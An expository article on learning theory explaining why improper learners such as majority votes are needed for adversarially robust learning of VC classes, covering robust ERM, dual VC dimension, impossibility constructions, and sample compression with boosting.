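# Improper learning as a defence against adversarial examples and data poisoning

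## Learners, hypothesis classes and the two kinds of attack

In machine learning theory, an improper learner is a training algorithm that is judged against the best predictor in a fixed family but may output something outside that family, such as a majority vote over several members. A proper learner must output a member of the family. In ordinary classification, this distinction makes little difference to how much data a learner needs, but it matters much more when someone attacks the system. An attacker can alter the inputs given to the finished predictor or the examples used to train it.

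Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a trained model misclassify them. They became a major research topic after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found that such changes could cause errors. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces an early example, a slightly changed picture of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that only an improper learner can succeed on some problems of this kind. Data poisoning is an attack on the training data. Voting helps against it too, but nobody has proved that voting is necessary there in the way that improper learning is necessary for some problems with adversarial examples.

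### Learning a classifier from examples

A binary classifier takes an input x and returns one of two labels, 0 or 1. For example, a clinic might record two measurements for every patient and want to predict who has a certain disease. Each patient is then a point in the plane, and a simple predictor gives the label 1 to everyone on one side of a straight line and 0 to everyone else. Such a predictor is called a halfspace, or a half-plane when the inputs lie in the plane. The set of all half-planes is an example of a hypothesis class, a set of predictors that the learner uses as a benchmark, trying to do as well as the best one in it. A class can be far richer. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) mentions the class of all neural networks with a given architecture.

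The standard definition of learning a class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and outputs a predictor. The predictor's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. In the realizable setting, some member of the class has zero error, and the learner must output a predictor with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the accuracy, and δ is the failure probability, which allows for samples that are unrepresentative by chance. The agnostic setting doesn't assume a perfect member. For example, no line is perfect if two patients with the same measurements can differ in health. The learner then only has to come within ε of the best error in the class, with the same probability. In both settings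 the required n may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the distribution.

The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. For the clinic, this is the line that misclassifies the fewest patients already on file. Whether ERM works depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

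Half-planes shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side. They never shatter four points, and Gourdeau's argument has two cases. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no half-plane can separate that point from the other three. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no half-plane can contain two opposite corners and leave out the other two. So d = 3 for half-planes. For halfspaces in p dimensions, d = p + 1.

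ERM works because d is finite. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d different labellings of n points once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718. For half-planes and 100 patients, that is at most about 744,000 labellings out of a conceivable 2^100, or roughly 10^30. For any single predictor, the error rate on a large sample is rarely far from the true error. Because the class has so few distinct behaviours, it is also unlikely that even one member has a large gap between the two. This property is called uniform convergence, and it means that with n of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², every member of the class has a training error within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ.

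The hypothesis that ERM picks then has a true error of at most its training error plus ε. That training error is no higher than the training error of the best hypothesis in the class, which is at most the best hypothesis's true error plus ε. ERM therefore gets within 2ε of the lowest true error in the class, and a somewhat larger sample reduces this gap to ε.

### Proper and improper learners

ERM is a proper learner because it always returns a member of the class. An improper learner may return any predictor, including one outside the class, but its error is still compared with the best error in the class. The improper predictors that matter most for robustness are majority votes, which output the label that most hypotheses in a set predict.

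A majority vote over half-planes is not always a half-plane. Suppose h₁ labels a point (u, v) as 1 when u > 0, h₂ does so when v > 0, and h₃ does so when u + v < 1. All three label (1/3, 1/3) as 1, so the majority vote there is 1. Only one of them labels each of the points (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3) as 1, so the vote at those points is 0. But (1/3, 1/3) is the centre of the triangle formed by those three points, and any half-plane that labels all three as 0 also labels everything in the triangle as 0, so no half-plane can reproduce the vote.

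One reason to allow improper learning is to save computing time. Gourdeau's example is the class of logical formulas that join three AND-clauses with ORs. If RP and NP are different, as is widely believed, no efficient algorithm can learn this class properly. But a larger class that contains all of these formulas does have an efficient learner, so an algorithm can learn them efficiently if it may output a member of the larger class.

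The saving in data is much smaller. In the realizable setting, any learner that chooses a hypothesis from the class that fits the training examples perfectly needs at most order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and every learner needs at least order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Requiring the learner to be proper therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by at most log(1/ε), ignoring constants, which is about 4.6 for an error target of 1%. Hanneke removed this factor in 2016 with an improper learner. Montasser (2026) notes in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that later work removes it with a majority vote over just three runs of ERM. Improper learning thus makes little difference to sample size in ordinary classification.

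### Attacks at test time

A test-time attack does not change the training data. A random example (x, y) arrives, and the attacker replaces x with another input z before the predictor receives it. Theorists describe the attacker's power by fixing a perturbation set U(x) for every x, which contains the inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. For images, a common choice lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount, so that a person would not notice. For the clinic, U(x) might be a disc of radius γ around the patient's point. The learner knows U in advance. Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) is never empty, so their theorems also cover substitutions unrelated to distance.

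The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that a random example has some perturbation in U(x) that h gets wrong:

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]

The predictor h makes a robust error on x if it mislabels even one z in U(x). If U(x) contains only x itself, robust risk is the same as ordinary error. If U(x) is instead a disc of radius γ around x, a half-plane makes a robust error on any patient who lies on the wrong side of the line or closer than γ to it. When every patient lies on the right side but closer than γ to the line, the half-plane has an ordinary error of 0 and a robust risk of 1.

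Robust learning has the same two settings as PAC learning. A problem is now realizable if some member of the class has a robust risk of 0, which for the clinic means a line with an empty strip of width γ on either side. The agnostic setting makes no such assumption, and the learner must come close to the best robust risk in the class.

ERM has a natural counterpart here, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Given a hypothesis class H and a training set S of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the rule is:

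RERM(S) = a member h of H that minimises (1/n) × (number of i such that h(z) ≠ yᵢ for at least one z in U(xᵢ))

In practice, engineers use adversarial training, which Hanneke and Shaeiri describe as arguably the most successful current defence. For each training example, the algorithm searches for a perturbation that the current network handles badly, then adjusts the network's parameters to fit the perturbed example. Montasser treats this as a heuristic for RERM. It is only a heuristic because the search can miss the worst perturbation and the adjustments can stop short of the best parameters.

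RERM is a proper learner. Montasser and colleagues point out that before 2019 the theoretical case for it rested on uniform convergence of the robust risk. A finite VC dimension does not guarantee this convergence. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of ways a class can label n points, but the robust error on a single example depends on the labels of every point in U(x), and U(x) may be infinite. Montasser and colleagues found a class with a VC dimension of 1 on which RERM and every other proper learner can fail, however large the sample.

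The formula for robust risk compares the prediction on a perturbed input with y, the label of the original input. Gourdeau instead compares it with the true label of the perturbed input, and proves that under this definition almost no class of predictors on bit strings is learnable for every distribution from random examples alone. From here on, the results on test-time attacks use the label of the original input.

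### Attacks at training time

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes b of the n training examples, a fraction η = b/n, but leaves the test input unchanged. At the clinic, someone might flip the recorded diagnoses of a few patients near the line, and ERM would draw the line somewhere else. Theorists studied this kind of corruption well before adversarial examples became popular, and Montasser traces it back to a noise model from 1993. Some attackers want to raise the error in general. Others want to cause an error on one known test input, which is called instance-targeted poisoning, and some of these attackers can use only correctly labelled examples. A guarantee against one kind of attack does not carry over to the other, because low robust risk is a property of a finished predictor and implies nothing about what the same algorithm would have produced from corrupted data. Montasser and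 colleagues state that their theorems assume clean training data. Voting connects the two problems, because if every voter trains on a different part of the data, a few bad examples can affect only a few of the voters.

### Dual VC dimension

Bounds for voting learners also involve the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped. Suppose a learner has a huge pool of hypotheses whose majority is right by a clear margin, and keeps only a small random sample of them. The sample's majority must match the pool's at every input at once, including whichever inputs the attacker picks. This is again uniform convergence, with hypotheses in place of data points, so the number of voters needed depends on the dual VC dimension.

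To find the ordinary VC dimension, one fixes a set of points and varies the hypothesis. The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of points and hypotheses, as Hu, Jayant and colleagues explain in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026). It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses on which the points produce every possible pattern of labels. The table lists one point from each region formed by the boundary lines of three half-planes, h₁, h₂ and h₃.

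| Point (u, v) | h₁: u > 0 | h₂: v > 0 | h₃: u + v < 1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns for h₁ and h₂ contain all four patterns of two labels, so d* is at least 2. All three columns together contain seven of the eight possible patterns. The missing one is 0, 0, 0, because a point with u ≤ 0 and v ≤ 0 has u + v < 1, so h₃ labels it 1. No three half-planes can produce all eight patterns, because three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions. Half-planes therefore have d* = 2, one less than their VC dimension, and halfspaces in p dimensions have d* = p and d = p + 1. Montasser lists halfspaces among the natural classes for which d* = d, which is exactly true when every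 boundary has to pass through the origin. In either case d* is of the same order as d.

For other classes d* can be much larger, but Assouad proved in 1983 that d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1 for every class. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) sketches the proof. Suppose that the points could produce every pattern of labels on some 2^(d+1) hypotheses. We can name each hypothesis with a different string of d + 1 binary digits. Since every pattern occurs, for each digit position there is a point that each hypothesis labels with the digit in that position of its own name. Each hypothesis therefore labels these d + 1 points with its own name. All possible names are in use, so the class shatters the d + 1 points, which contradicts its VC dimension being d.

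*An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) gives a simple class for which d* is exponential in d. The class has 2^r numbered hypotheses. The inputs are all sets of these numbers, and hypothesis i labels a set 1 if it contains i. Any pattern of labels on the hypotheses corresponds to some set, so d* = 2^r. But a class needs at least 2^q hypotheses to shatter q points, so d cannot exceed r, and the digit trick from Assouad's proof shows that it equals r. Some classes reach Assouad's limit exactly, according to Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2024), in *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings*. With d = 10, d* can be 2,047, so a sample bound that contains a factor of d* may be exponential in d.

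## Why a learner confined to its class can fail against adversarial examples

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every proper learner can fail on a class of VC dimension 1, even in the realizable setting. The proof uses hypotheses that are right almost everywhere, each with a few errors that no other hypothesis shares. Three such hypotheses are enough to illustrate the idea.

### Three points and three hypotheses

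Suppose three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, have perturbation sets that do not overlap, and each set U(xᵢ) contains a point zᵢ other than xᵢ. Hypothesis hᵢ labels zᵢ as 0 and every other input as 1, and the class contains only h₁, h₂ and h₃. Its VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis labels two different inputs as 0.

The data come from two of the three inputs, each with probability 1/2, and the correct label is always 1. Suppose the two are x₁ and x₂. Then h₃ has a robust risk of 0 because its only error is at z₃, which the attacker cannot reach from x₁ or x₂. Both h₁ and h₂ have an ordinary error of 0 but a robust risk of 1/2.

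A proper learner that sees one example, x₁ with the label 1, can rule out h₁, which has a robust risk of 1/2 whatever the other input is. The right choice is h₃ if the other input is x₂, and h₂ if it is x₃. The example is equally likely in both cases, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives a robust risk of 1/2. If the pair of inputs was picked at random, the expected robust risk is 1/4, and no proper rule does better.

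A majority vote of all three hypotheses has a robust risk of 0, because no perturbation causes more than one of them to err. The vote doesn't depend on the example. It is the constant predictor 1, which is not in the class.

More data would solve the proper learner's problem here. The probability that n examples are all copies of the same input is 1/2^(n−1), so the expected robust risk falls to 1/2^(n+1), or about 0.05% when n = 10. Proving the theorem requires a class for which no fixed number of examples is enough.

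### The gap between two VC dimensions

Whether uniform convergence can justify RERM depends on how many patterns of robust errors the class can produce. Each hypothesis h defines a function that takes a labelled example and returns 1 if h makes a robust error on it and 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust loss class. If this class has a finite VC dimension, RERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to that dimension. Without an attacker, the loss class has the same VC dimension as the hypothesis class, so ERM only needs d to be finite.

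Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that a class's VC dimension under attack can be larger or smaller than its ordinary VC dimension, depending on the class and the attacker. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which it is smaller. The class contains every possible predictor on an infinite domain, and the attacker can replace any input with any other. The ordinary VC dimension is infinite, but any predictor that uses both labels makes a robust error on every example. Only the two constant predictors are worth considering, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to identify the right one.

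Montasser and colleagues proved that the gap has no limit. Their construction starts with m inputs x₁, …, xₘ whose perturbation sets U(xᵢ) are disjoint. Each string b of m binary digits has a signature set Z_b, which contains one new point from U(xᵢ) for every i where the i-th digit of b is 1. The new point cannot be xᵢ or belong to any earlier signature set. Hypothesis h_b labels the points of Z_b as 0 and everything else as 1.

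With m = 2 there are four hypotheses. Let p and p′ be the private points in U(x₁), and q and q′ the private points in U(x₂). Then Z₁₀ = {p}, Z₀₁ = {q}, Z₁₁ = {p′, q′}, and Z₀₀ is empty.

| Hypothesis | Label of p | Label of p′ | Label of q | Label of q′ | Robust error on x₁ | Robust error on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| h₁₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
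| h₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The last two columns contain all four combinations, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples (x₁, 1) and (x₂, 1). No two of the label columns do. Both results extend to every m. To shatter two inputs, the hypothesis class would need a hypothesis h_b that labels both as 0, so both inputs would have to lie in the same signature set Z_b. But every other hypothesis then labels both as 1, so no hypothesis gives them different labels. The VC dimension of the hypothesis class therefore stays at 1 as m grows. The robust loss class shatters all m examples, because h_b makes a robust error on xᵢ exactly when the i-th digit of b is 1.

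### From the gap to the impossibility theorem

A proper learner can still succeed when the robust loss class is large. In the class just described, the string of m zeros gives the constant predictor 1, which never makes a robust error on these examples, and a proper learner could always return it. The next step of the proof removes this option.

To defeat a learner that receives n examples, Montasser and colleagues build the class on 3n inputs and keep only the hypotheses whose strings contain exactly n ones. Each remaining hypothesis makes robust errors on n of the 3n inputs. The data distribution is uniform over a subset of 2n inputs, all labelled 1. One hypothesis in the class makes all its robust errors on the other n inputs, so the problem is realizable. The three-point example is the case n = 1.

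The learner's n examples include at most n of the 2n inputs that can occur. Suppose they include exactly n. Half of the 2n unseen inputs can occur, but the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones. It must choose a hypothesis that fails on n inputs, and it does best to choose one that fails only on unseen inputs. On average, n/2 of those failures are on inputs that can occur. Each such input has probability 1/(2n), so the expected robust risk is (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4. If the sample contains repeats, the learner has seen fewer inputs and does no better.

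This is an average over all the ways of choosing the 2n inputs, so for every proper learner at least one choice gives an expected robust risk of at least 1/4. If the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Hence, for every n and every proper learner, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk after n examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Because no hypothesis here can fail on more than half of the inputs that occur, the same calculation with a maximum risk of 1/2 raises 1/7 to 1/3.

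So far the class depends on n, and a learner could succeed by collecting more data. The last step combines the classes for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one. Each gets its own block of 3n inputs, with all the perturbation sets disjoint. In a plain union, a hypothesis from one block would have no errors near the inputs of another, so the learner could succeed by picking a hypothesis from the wrong block. Montasser and colleagues therefore change every hypothesis to also label the original inputs of all other blocks as 0, which makes a hypothesis from the wrong block fail on every example.

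The VC dimension of the combined class is still 1. For example, no hypothesis labels two original inputs from different blocks both as 1, because each hypothesis labels every original input outside its own block as 0. Whatever sample size a proper learner uses, the block built for that size contains a distribution on which the learner fails, so its sample complexity is infinite.

An improper learner can solve the same problem without any data. When the perturbation sets are ordinary balls, no hypothesis in the class labels a whole ball as 0, so in the realizable setting every example has the label 1, and a predictor that always outputs 1 is correct. This solution is specific to this class, but Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets.

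### How far the result depends on its premises

The class is artificial, since its hypotheses are wrong at scattered points and nobody would choose them to describe patients or images. The result is also fragile, because adding the constant predictor 1 to the class would let a proper learner succeed in the realizable setting while raising the VC dimension to at most 2. More familiar classes can behave well without any such change. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes, for instance, that linear predictors attacked within a norm ball have a proper robust learner. The theorem shows that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee proper robust learning, but it leaves open which classes of practical interest are affected.

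Proper learners can fail even under a more lenient rule, where a predictor fails on x only if it mislabels more than a share ρ of the perturbations in U(x). Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) showed this in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* by replacing the private points with private regions. Every hypothesis errs on a common region that fills exactly a share ρ of the ball around each input. At the inputs where a hypothesis is meant to fail, it also errs on a small region of its own, so its total share of errors exceeds ρ. The VC dimension is still at most 1, and proper learners fail with the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7.

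This shows that isolated points are not essential, but the sharp threshold matters a good deal. With 30 inputs, each private region fills less than a billionth of its ball, so a hypothesis that fails and one that passes agree on almost all of the ball. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss instead rises gradually with the share of mislabelled perturbations, minimising the training loss is enough to learn every class of finite VC dimension.

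*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives the learner a different advantage. The attacker can move an input by at most r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best hypothesis does against an attacker with a slightly larger radius. This could break the 2019 construction, because a private point might lie in the outer ring that only the stronger attacker can reach. The paper therefore gives each hypothesis infinitely many private points that converge on every input where it should fail. On a line, the points for an input xⱼ are xⱼ + r/q, xⱼ + r/q², xⱼ + r/q³ and so on, with a different prime number q for each hypothesis so that no two hypotheses share a point. Every ball around xⱼ, however small, contains some of these points, so the two attackers succeed on exactly the same inputs. To cover all sample sizes at once, the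 construction also needs a device from the 2019 one, which makes each hypothesis fail on every block except its own.

So proper learners fail even with Euclidean balls, a VC dimension of 1 and some tolerance in the radius. With tolerance, though, a learner only needs to go slightly outside the class. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM and then give each input the label that the resulting hypothesis assigns to most of a small ball around it. In the example above, this removes all the private errors.

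The perturbation sets don't have to be disjoint. The argument can be adapted as long as each set has enough points that belong to no other. For example, if the patients in the clinic's plane lay on a small circle, the discs of radius γ around them would overlap heavily, but each would still extend beyond all the others in its own direction and so contain points that no other disc does. Some separation is necessary, though, because if all the perturbation sets were identical, a hypothesis would fail on every example with a given label or on none of them.

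The size of the perturbation sets matters more. With m inputs, each set must hold 2^(m−1) private points, one for every string with a 1 in that input's position. If no set has more than k points, RERM works, because the VC dimension of the robust loss class is then at most of order d log k, by a lemma of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that Ashtiani and colleagues use. This bound covers digital images. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has 150,528 numbers, and if the attacker can set each to 17 different values, log₂ k is about 615,000. RERM therefore never needs unlimited data on such images, but this guarantee may require hundreds of thousands of times as many examples as d alone would suggest. Montasser and colleagues point out that their construction makes a factor of log k unavoidable for proper learners on some problems, whereas an improper learner can avoid any dependence on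 k.

The remaining premise is the worst-case distribution. PAC learning requires one sample size n that works for all distributions, so the proof can use a distribution built for whatever n the learner has fixed. Given enough examples, RERM succeeds on any single distribution in the proof. In the block built for n = 1,000, the data come from 2,000 inputs, and a learner needs about 16,000 random examples on average to see them all. After that, only one hypothesis in the class has no robust error on the training set, and RERM must return it. Larger blocks need more examples, so someone who doesn't know the distribution cannot say in advance how many are enough.

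The hard distributions also make generalisation unusually difficult, because a hypothesis's robust errors on the inputs seen so far are almost no guide to where its other errors lie. Real data may well be more informative. But the average of 1/4 holds over the whole family of distributions, so a proper learner does badly on a typical member of the family, not just on one exceptional case.

### Consequences for adversarial training

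The proof assumes only that the learner returns a member of the class. It therefore applies to RERM with any rule for breaking ties, and to methods that minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function used in place of the error count because it is easier to optimise. Changing the surrogate, penalising large weights or searching harder for bad perturbations may all help on a particular dataset, but these changes cannot produce a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension if the output stays in the class. The uniform convergence arguments used before 2019 could not produce one either, since they would have justified a proper learner too.

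RERM can still be a useful component of an improper learner. Montasser compares an attacker who sees the output of one RERM run before picking a perturbation with an attacker who must pick one perturbation to use against many runs, each trained on a fresh sample of size n. With the first attacker, the expected robust risk need not shrink as n grows. With the second, in the realizable setting, the share of runs fooled is small for most examples and averages order d/n across examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In the 2019 class, a private point fools only the runs that returned one particular hypothesis. The attacker must fool at least half of the runs to change their majority vote, which is much harder than fooling one.

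The theorem raises the possibility of a gap between proper and improper learning for neural networks, but Montasser and colleagues left open whether one exists for specific network classes, such as all networks with a given architecture and a limit on the size of the weights. Showing that some networks behave like the hypotheses h_b would not prove a gap, because enlarging a class can make it easier for a proper learner. Adding a constant predictor can do this, and common architectures can represent constant predictors. Whether a learner is improper also depends on the choice of class, because a majority vote of several networks can be built as a single larger network, which belongs to a larger class.

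Experiments do not settle whether confining a learner to its class makes it fail against adversarial examples. Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarially trained networks can make far more robust errors on new data than on their training data, even when their ordinary error rates on the two are similar. Montasser and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt uniform convergence. The finding is consistent with their theorem, but also with a simple shortage of data. For a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in p dimensions, Schmidt and colleagues proved that ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least order √p/log p. This proof compares ordinary learning with robust learning, so it gives no evidence that an improper learner would need less data than a proper one.

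## Robust learning of every VC class by boosting and compression

To prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, Montasser and colleagues constructed one. In the realizable setting, the number of examples it needs for a robust risk of at most ε is at most of order

(d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ)

where d* is the dual VC dimension. The perturbation sets do not appear in this bound, so they can be infinite and can overlap in any way.

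The learner outputs a majority vote over members of the class, each trained by RERM on a small part of the data. The proof must show that some such vote makes no robust error on the training set, and that it also does well on new examples. The second part uses sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986.

### Why a predictor rebuilt from few examples generalises

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates compression with rectangles. Suppose the hypotheses are rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, and the learner returns the smallest rectangle around all the points labelled 1. At most four examples determine this rectangle, one for each side. Those examples are enough to redraw the rectangle and recover the label of every other example, however large the sample is.

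A sample compression scheme of size k generalises this. One rule picks at most k examples from the sample, sometimes with a few bits of extra information. A second rule turns them into a predictor that labels the entire sample correctly. For robust learning, Montasser and colleagues also require the predictor to label every perturbation of every training example correctly.

Their proof that such a predictor generalises is short. Fix k positions in the sample, such as the first, the fourth and the ninth. The examples in those positions determine a predictor, and the other n − k examples are independent of it, so they serve as fresh test data. If the predictor's robust risk is above ε, each of these examples has a probability of more than ε of exposing a robust error. The probability that none of them does is less than (1 − ε)^(n−k). There are n^k ways to choose k positions in order, with repeats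 allowed. So the probability that any choice at all gives a predictor with a robust risk above ε and no robust error on the sample is at most

n^k · (1 − ε)^(n−k) ≤ n^k · e^(−ε(n−k))

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that the second rule can rebuild from k examples, and that makes no robust error on the sample, satisfies

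robust risk ≤ (k · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

With k = 100 and δ = 1%, the bound is 9.3% for 10,000 examples and 1.2% for 100,000.

The bound from this argument depends on the number of ways to choose k examples, whereas a uniform convergence bound depends on the number of error patterns of the class. A robust error either occurs on an example or does not, so the size of U(x) does not affect the bound. The rebuilt predictor can also lie outside the class.

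The class that proper learners cannot learn robustly shows why this last freedom matters. Consider a block of 3m inputs in which each hypothesis fails on exactly m. If the sample contains the 2m inputs on which a given hypothesis succeeds, no other hypothesis in the class fits the sample robustly, so a proper scheme has to reconstruct that one. With m = 10 there are about 30 million such hypotheses but only 27,000 ordered triples of inputs, so three stored examples are too few to identify every hypothesis. The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with m, while the number of ways to store k examples grows only polynomially, so no fixed k is enough for every m.

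A vote over three hypotheses needs only three stored examples, however large m is. Running RERM on any one training example gives a hypothesis h. If h makes a robust error on another training example, running RERM on that example gives a different hypothesis h′. If h′ also makes a robust error somewhere in the sample, running RERM on one example that h gets wrong together with one that h′ gets wrong gives a hypothesis h″ that differs from both. No two hypotheses in the block share a private error, so at least two of the three are right on every perturbation.

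Staying inside the class is not such an obstacle when there is no attacker. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of VC dimension d has a proper compression scheme for ordinary error of size at most 2^O(d), meaning 2 to the power of a constant times d.

### Building a vote with no robust training error

Most classes lack the private errors that make three voters enough. For the general case, Montasser and colleagues adapted a construction from *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015), which gave the first compression scheme for ordinary error whose size depends only on d.

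The algorithm first runs RERM on every subset of s training examples and pools the resulting hypotheses as candidate voters. Ordinary PAC theory supplies one value of s, of order d, that suffices for every distribution on which some member of the class has zero error. For each such distribution, there are s examples such that every member of the class that fits them has an error below 1/3. With n = 1,000 and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets.

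Next, the learner inflates the training set by adding, for each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), every point of U(xᵢ) with the label yᵢ. At the clinic, each patient's point becomes a disc of points with the same diagnosis. Two discs with different diagnoses cannot overlap, because in the realizable setting some member of the class labels every disc correctly. A vote that labels every point of the inflated set correctly has no robust error on the original set. The task is now ordinary classification, except that the training set may be infinite.

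The later boosting step keeps a weight for every training point, so it needs a finite set. If two points have the same label and every hypothesis in the pool makes the same prediction on both, any vote over the pool also gives both the same prediction, so the learner can drop one of them. For half-planes, 1,000 boundary lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions, so one point per region and label is enough, however many discs there are. For a general class, the Sauer–Shelah lemma applied to the dual class shows that a pool of K ≥ d* hypotheses splits the inputs into at most (eK/d*)^d* groups. Since K is at most n^s, the number of points left, N, is at most n to a power of order d·d*.

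The central step shows that the pool always contains a weak hypothesis, one that does moderately better than guessing. Suppose the N remaining points have arbitrary weights that add up to 1. Some member of the class is right on all of them, so by the choice of s there are s points among them, z₁ to z_s, such that every member of the class that fits these s points has a weighted error below 1/3. Each of the s points lies in the perturbation set of some training example, even if the point itself never occurred in the training data. The learner has trained a hypothesis on a subset that includes all of those examples. RERM made that hypothesis right on every perturbation of its training examples, including z₁ to z_s, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

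This is compatible with the failure of RERM as a robust learner, because the weights are fixed before the learner chooses a hypothesis and so cannot be chosen to target that hypothesis's errors. With fixed weights, the weighted error is an ordinary error rate, and a finite VC dimension is enough to control it.

Because a weak hypothesis exists for every choice of weights, a good vote must exist too. Moran and Yehudayoff derive this from von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games. If one player picks a point and the other picks a voter, the theorem provides a single weighting of the voters under which every point gets at least 2/3 of the vote for its correct label. Montasser and colleagues find an approximate version with a boosting algorithm called α-Boost:

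1. Give all N points equal weight.
2. Find a hypothesis in the pool with a weighted error below 1/3 and add it to the vote.
3. Multiply the weight of every point that it labels correctly by e^(−2α), where α is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Repeat from the second step, for T rounds in all.

Points that the voters often get wrong become heavier, which forces later voters to get them right. In every round, more than two thirds of the weight is on correctly labelled points, so without the rescaling the total would shrink by at least a fixed factor. A point that too few voters got right would keep too much weight and eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. This reasoning shows that after T rounds, the share of voters that are right at any given point is at least

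2/3 − (2/3)·α − ln N / (2αT)

For example, with α = 1/12 and T = 108 · ln N, this is 2/3 − 1/18 − 1/18 = 5/9. The dropped points behave like the ones the learner kept, so the majority vote is correct on the whole inflated set and has zero robust training error.

This vote already gives a sample bound, though a slightly worse one. We can rebuild the vote from s·T training examples. T grows with ln N, which is of order d·d*·log n, so the compressed sample has size of order d²·d*·log n.

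The last step thins the vote to remove the extra factor of d·log n. It picks voters at random from the T in the full vote. By uniform convergence for the dual class, some selection of order d* voters has vote shares within 1/18 of the original ones at every possible input at once. The correct label had at least 5/9 of the votes, and 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, so it still has a majority at every point. The number of voters no longer depends on n, although the constant is not small. Moran and Yehudayoff's version of this step needs a number of voters proportional to d* divided by the square of the permitted deviation, which gives a factor of 18² = 324. Each voter comes from s training examples, with s of order d, so k = O(d·d*) examples are enough to rebuild the thinned vote.

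### The sample bound and its worst case

With this k, the compression guarantee bounds the robust risk by a quantity of order (d·d*·log n + log(1/δ))/n. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the bound at the start of the section. The factor d comes from the number of examples used to train each voter, and d* from the number of voters.

Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is about d²/ε for halfspaces, where d* is of order d, and 2^O(d)/ε in the worst case, where d* is exponential in d. For a class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the bound scales with d·d* = 20,470, whereas the number of examples needed for ordinary learning scales with d = 10. The same method handles more than two labels if d is replaced by the graph dimension, which is the VC dimension of the functions that record whether h(x) = y for each pair (x, y).

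Nobody had shown that robust learning needs so much data. The general lower bound was still of order d/ε, the same as for learning without an attacker, and Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d could be made linear. Their exponential bound remained the best known in terms of d alone until August 2026, when Montasser proved a linear one by analysing bagging directly, without compression.

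In 2019, better compression schemes looked like a possible route to that goal. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class has a scheme of size O(d) for ordinary error. Chernikov describes this conjecture as still open, but in November 2026 Cai and colleagues reduced the size from exponential to order d²·log²d. A system of AI agents found the proof autonomously. The scheme avoids the factor d* by using stored inputs, without labels, to specify which hypotheses to include in the vote.

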